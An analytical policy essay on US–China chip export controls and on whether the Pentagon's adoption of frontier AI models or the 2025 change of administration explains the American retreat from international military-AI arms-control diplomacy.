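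The United States and China appear to have traded concessions. In DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, the sociologist Junmin Wang discussed the American easing alongside China's decision to suspend its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society traced the truce to a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, when both sides pledged to avoid major escalations, especially new controls on chips or rare earths. Each government held back a measure that would have hurt the other, but they were bargaining over supply chains, and neither is known to have asked for a limit on military AI in return.

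Chips suit bargaining better than models do. Customs officers can count them, and the Commerce Department can refuse the next license if a deal breaks down. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who took part in the talks with China, also has some control over chip exports but not over the Pentagon's models. Commerce's export control bureau announced in November that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its newest chip rule (BIS, 2026).

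#### What if Beijing does not want the chips?

Lizzi Lee explained in DigiChina's May forum that Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips but that Beijing had held up earlier purchases, partly because it feared depending on American technology. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). When China began to admit the chips, it required companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

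By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Lawder and Chiacu report that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the delay, Beijing may want American chips again. For now, its reluctance to buy them has weakened what looked like Washington's best bargaining tool in AI.

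#### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also rent time on advanced chips in data centers abroad. A new American rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

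BIS does not seem to have issued the rule to open a negotiation. It presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls, and asked nothing of Beijing. The day after the summit, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place," so he was not threatening more. Xi still met Trump despite the tighter controls and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but nothing suggests that the controls led to that conversation.

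Even so, the rule could become useful in a negotiation. Washington may be able to cut off computing power that Tencent rents, whereas it cannot take back chips it has sold to the company. It could offer licenses for limited access on condition that China publish its own version of the Shenzhen understanding, and withdraw them if China later disowned it. But the Chinese military might benefit from the extra computing power. Triolo doubts the whole approach, arguing that escalating to force a compromise has caused collateral damage without creating stable leverage, and that each new control invites retaliation.

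The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden-era rule that created the category. If the two governments wanted to trade limits on model transfers, Washington would probably need a new control first.

None of this leverage depends on military use. The United States could grant or refuse the same chip licenses if its forces had never used Claude or Gemini. Chip controls are therefore evidence that American strength in AI gives Washington something to bargain with, but not that putting frontier models into the armed forces does.

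### Going first

Hayes thought the United States should rely less on bargaining chips and more on public first steps. It could announce and make a modest cut that did not endanger its security, then challenge Moscow to match it. He suggested retiring the B-52 bomber, which he considered nearly obsolete. The Air Force still flies the B-52 more than fifty years later, which lends some support to his point that weapons are hard to give up.

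The United States could try this with AI while giving up very little. Trump could reissue the rule on AI in nuclear decisions that he rescinded in June, and invite Xi to publish a Chinese equivalent. American officials say that humans will stay in those decisions anyway. In the toy calculation, *c* would be close to zero, so the step would be worth taking even if China was unlikely to respond. Washington has already made the promise publicly, so Beijing has little reason to offer anything for it now. This weakens the objection that the United States would be giving away something for which China might have made concessions.

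## Whether the models or the change of government explains the American retreat

The United States stopped leading international work on military AI around the time its forces began buying frontier models in quantity. One change may have caused the other, or both may have resulted from something else, such as the 2024 election.

### Integration and diplomacy on one timeline

| Period | Integration | Diplomacy |
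|---|---|---|
| September–December 2024 | Claude becomes available to defense agencies; OpenAI and Anduril start work on drone defenses | US endorses the Seoul Blueprint, votes for the autonomous weapons resolution and agrees with China on nuclear launch |
| January–August 2025 | Claude Gov enters use; four developers win agreements worth up to $200 million each | Work under the Political Declaration stops, at an unknown date after the change of administration |
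| September–December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens to about three million personnel | US votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command systems |
| January–March 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms; forces reportedly use Claude in Venezuela and Iran | US does not endorse the REAIM text and opposes the term "human control" in Geneva |
| May–August 2026 | Eight companies agree to put AI on classified networks; Trump issues NSPM-11 | US and China agree to restart talks on AI |
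| September–November 2026 | Rules for writing military software with AI take effect | US and China agree on a dialogue, an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in major military actions; Geneva talks continue without a promise of binding rules |

In late 2024, the US military was just beginning to integrate the models, and American diplomacy was active. From early 2025 to March 2026, integration sped up while American multilateral work stopped. By the autumn of 2026, integration was fast and multilateral work was still weak, but Trump and Xi were discussing AI again.

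The military's use of the models increased throughout, while American diplomacy on restraint collapsed and then partly recovered. The models could explain both the collapse and the recovery only if they affected some kinds of diplomacy more than others. That is possible, because a Pentagon in a hurry to adopt AI might accept an incident channel with China and still resist the testing recommended in the REAIM text.

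The order of events makes it less likely that the models caused the retreat. The Declaration's working groups had lapsed and American diplomats had cast their first votes against the UN resolutions before GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth issued his contract order, or the models were reportedly used in Venezuela and Iran. The timing does not rule the models out, because a government can remove limits ahead of purchases it is planning. But those who blame the models would then have to show that plans to buy them influenced the diplomats.

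### Four explanations

#### Military use of the models

If the models drove the retreat, the United States should have resisted most where its uses of them were at stake, and less on other subjects. Its refusal to endorse the REAIM text, which covers decision support, fits that explanation. Its conduct elsewhere fits less well. It was the only country to vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which had nothing to do with language models. A General Assembly committee approved that resolution by 178 votes to 1 on October 29, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

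The United States also objected in November to a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, which passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union objected too, so the opposition was not unique to Washington. Still, the American objection suggests that the US position on AI at the UN concerns much more than the Pentagon's software.

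#### The new administration's hostility to multilateral AI rules

If the change of government explains the retreat, we would expect a break in early 2025 that affected civilian as well as military AI but left room for deals outside the UN. The record fits this fairly closely. The working groups stopped when the government changed, American diplomats gave national sovereignty as a reason for their votes, and Trump was willing to discuss AI directly with Xi. The administration's wider outlook also fits. Just Security quotes Trump as saying that he does not "need international law."

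In its first year, the administration accepted some UN measures on security. In the fall of 2025 the United States joined the consensus on a resolution about cybersecurity talks, though it warned against adding to the UN budget. The small arms resolution also passed without a vote that year, as it had every year since 2022. The United States therefore seems to have opposed UN action on AI earlier than on some other subjects. This is consistent with a particular dislike of AI rules, but also with a wish to protect American military AI programs.

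American reluctance to accept binding rules also predates this administration. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch said the United States, India, Israel and Russia had exploited the consensus rule in the Geneva talks. The change of government explains why Washington abandoned pledges and resolutions it had once supported, but it explains much less about Washington's opposition to a treaty.

#### Strained relations with allies

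Quarrels with allies should have reduced cooperation mainly where the United States needed allied support, and allied governments should have become less willing to sign texts that Washington might oppose. Some evidence of this comes from A Coruña, where delegates blamed the strained relations for other countries' hesitation. Horowitz and Kahn add that two of the countries that have led the REAIM process are NATO members whose relationship with Washington has fundamentally changed.

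But the explanation accounts for other governments' behavior better than for that of the United States. Denmark has a reason to distrust Washington after a quarrel over Greenland, but the quarrel does not explain why Washington would vote against a resolution that asks for three days of informal discussion. The strain also did not stop allies from working on military AI. In *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, a statement to the UN in the fall of 2025, Dutch diplomats promised that their country and South Korea would carry the effort forward.

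#### China's own refusals

China stayed out of the Political Declaration in 2023 and declined to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024, months before Trump took office. It had also resisted nuclear arms talks for months before the Lima meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. If these refusals caused the American retreat, Washington should have lost interest soon afterward and returned when China became more willing.

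Washington stayed engaged after China's refusals. When China stayed out of the Declaration, the Biden administration held a plenary and set up working groups, and after the Seoul refusal it secured the nuclear statement within ten weeks. The later return to bilateral talks fits the prediction better, since Beijing was willing to take part. China's refusals help explain why the multilateral texts were worth less to the United States, which would have accepted limits that its main rival had not, but they do not explain why the United States, having accepted this since 2023, stopped doing so in 2025.

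### Why these cases cannot settle the question

In 2025, the United States changed governments and its forces went from using few frontier models to many. Of the four possible combinations of government and model use, only Biden with few models and Trump with many lasted long enough to study.

The first half of 2025 is the closest available case to a Trump administration with few commercial frontier models in military use. The military was already using Claude, but the other large agreements and the platform for ordinary staff came later. If work on the Declaration stopped in those months, the change of government was probably enough to stop it. The date it stopped is uncertain, however, so this period provides useful but limited evidence.

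Allied quarrels and Chinese refusals make the problem worse, because they bring the number of possible causes to four, and there are only three phases to compare. Two analysts could explain the same record in different ways. One could attribute the retreat almost entirely to the change of government. The other could attribute it partly to the change of government and partly to the models, and explain the 2026 talks by a change of mind in Beijing.

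The two causes may also be connected, since Trump's officials may dislike international rules partly because they want to deploy AI without delay. Their objection on behalf of "warfighters" fits this motive, but their vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI does not, as that panel is civilian.

Other countries offer a little evidence on this question. Hiebert describes Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022, which found that China's military was prototyping AI to pilot combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets. China has therefore adopted military AI quickly and refused to endorse some limits on it, without an American election or contracts with American developers. This suggests that any military eager to use AI may be wary of limits, whether or not it buys commercial frontier models. However, Britain and France, which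 also have nuclear weapons and advanced forces, endorsed the Pathways to Action.

### What foreign officials have said about American practice

The clearest sign of lost credibility would be a foreign official rejecting an American proposal and citing the Pentagon's use of commercial models as the reason. The closest examples come from China.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on March 3, 2026, gives spokesperson Mao Ning's answer to a question about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. Each side cited the other's behavior. Mao called the United States the "leading source of instability in cyberspace." A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, quoted in the reporter's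 question, justified the plan by China's own "lack of guardrails."

Jiang Bin's March 11 remarks for the defense ministry were broader. Besides condemning unrestricted military use, Jiang warned against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions," according to the ministry's English text in Tencent News. That phrase would cover decision support as well as weapons. But Jiang was answering a reporter and did not mention any American proposal. Two months later, Xi agreed to restart talks on AI with Trump.

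Later Chinese statements were milder. On June 15, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, addressed the UN discussions of military AI in Geneva, an obvious opportunity to criticize Washington. Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), reports that he asked for human control of weapons "at all times" and does not mention American practice. On September 16, Defense Minister Dong Jun called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI grew, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

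Beijing may be gaining from the American retreat in a less direct way. On December 6, a Chinese air force official told representatives of more than 30 countries at a seminar in Zhuhai that the world needed closer coordination on rules for unmanned systems and an "open, inclusive and multilateral platform," according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). The seminar took place the day before an air show at which the air force planned to display its unmanned equipment. China gives up little by offering a forum while Washington offers none. But the American withdrawal created that opening, which would exist even if the Pentagon had never bought a commercial model.

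#### The Geneva session of March 2026

The expert group on autonomous weapons met from March 2 to 6, within days of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the American delegation would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this proposal, objecting that it would not be enough to protect civilians or uphold international law.

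The American wording would set a lower standard. An officer who trusted a faulty recommendation might have acted in good faith and with care, yet had no real control over what the weapon did. Delegations therefore had a reason to oppose it whatever they thought of the Pentagon's contracts. Varella, who works for a disarmament group, says the dispute and the use of AI in targeting provide "context" for the American position, but does not attribute that connection to any delegation.

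The arguments Varella attributes to particular governments were about the draft text. Some delegations opposed the term "human control" because existing law does not use it. Pakistan, which is not an American treaty ally, replied that states should ask whether the safeguards met the challenges of this century. Belgium, a NATO member, warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree." During the week, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a bloc of African states joined. American conduct may have encouraged some of them, but the approaching end of the group's mandate was also a good reason to take a position.

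Campaigners made the connection more plainly. On March 3, during the session, Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a "clear sign" that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Such arguments can reach governments because campaigners lobby delegations. But Human Rights Watch already wanted a treaty, so its criticism does not show that any state has lost faith in American promises.

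### Reasons and pretexts

A skeptic could reply that governments cite American conduct to justify positions they already hold. The record largely supports this in China's case, where the Anthropic dispute supplied new examples for an existing policy. In a position paper online by May 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control." In April 2025, the ministry used almost the same words and urged major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage through AI." Jiang repeated both points in March 2026.

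India also had legal reservations. In November 2025, it supported the resolution on military AI as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, explaining that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India, 2025). This disagreement is long-running, and American use of AI would not change it.

A pretext can still do damage if other people find it convincing. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveys Chinese articles and social media posts on the dispute. Washington has long warned that Chinese companies must help their government. The Chinese writers applied the same argument to American companies, asking how far anyone could trust American AI if the Pentagon could compel access to it. The survey concludes that this commentary serves Beijing's interest in making American policy look chaotic at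 home, but also that it identifies a real contradiction. An undecided government could see that contradiction without trusting China.

One way to separate reasons from pretexts is to look for governments that changed their position after learning of American practice. China's demands stayed the same. Support for the autonomous weapons resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee also changed little, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It rose to 163 in the fall of 2026, after the reports from Venezuela and Iran.

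These votes measure support for restraint, not confidence in the United States, which had itself turned against the resolution by 2025. Confidence is harder to measure because the United States has made few multilateral proposals since then for other governments to reject. The scarcity of open rejections is therefore weak evidence that American credibility survived. A better test would be whether former partners returned if the United States tried to revive the Political Declaration.

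### Pressure from commands and suppliers

Military use of the models could also have affected diplomacy from inside the United States, if commands or companies asked negotiators to oppose limits. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions. When Trump renamed the Pentagon in September 2025, Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality," in a speech that Hiebert quotes. But he was a political leader stating a general preference before most staff had access to the models, so the speech is not evidence that a command was defending a tool it had come to depend on.

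OpenAI's contract does touch on the terms that negotiators were arguing about in Geneva. According to wording that Varella calls alleged, it bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than human control, so the clause may restrict very little at present. If the United States joined a treaty that required human control, the clause would become stricter without any change to the contract.

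The Pentagon therefore may have had a contractual reason to resist the term in March 2026, days after OpenAI announced the agreement. But the American preference for "human judgment" is older than the agreement.

The suppliers also had different interests. Anthropic lost business because it wanted limits. Hiebert writes that the dispute gave momentum to defense start-ups trying to put AI directly into weapons, work that a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict.

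States can raise industrial interests openly in these talks. At the expert group's last session of 2026, Turkey asked for the record to state that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate "research, development and industrial activities" or require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. The statement does not show whether a Turkish company requested it. Turkey's position is not evidence of Washington's, but it suggests wording to look for in American proposals.

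Companies that lobby US federal officials must file quarterly reports listing the agencies they contacted and the issues they raised. If a frontier developer's report named the State Department and the Geneva talks, that would be a good lead, although these reports rarely show which words a company wanted changed.
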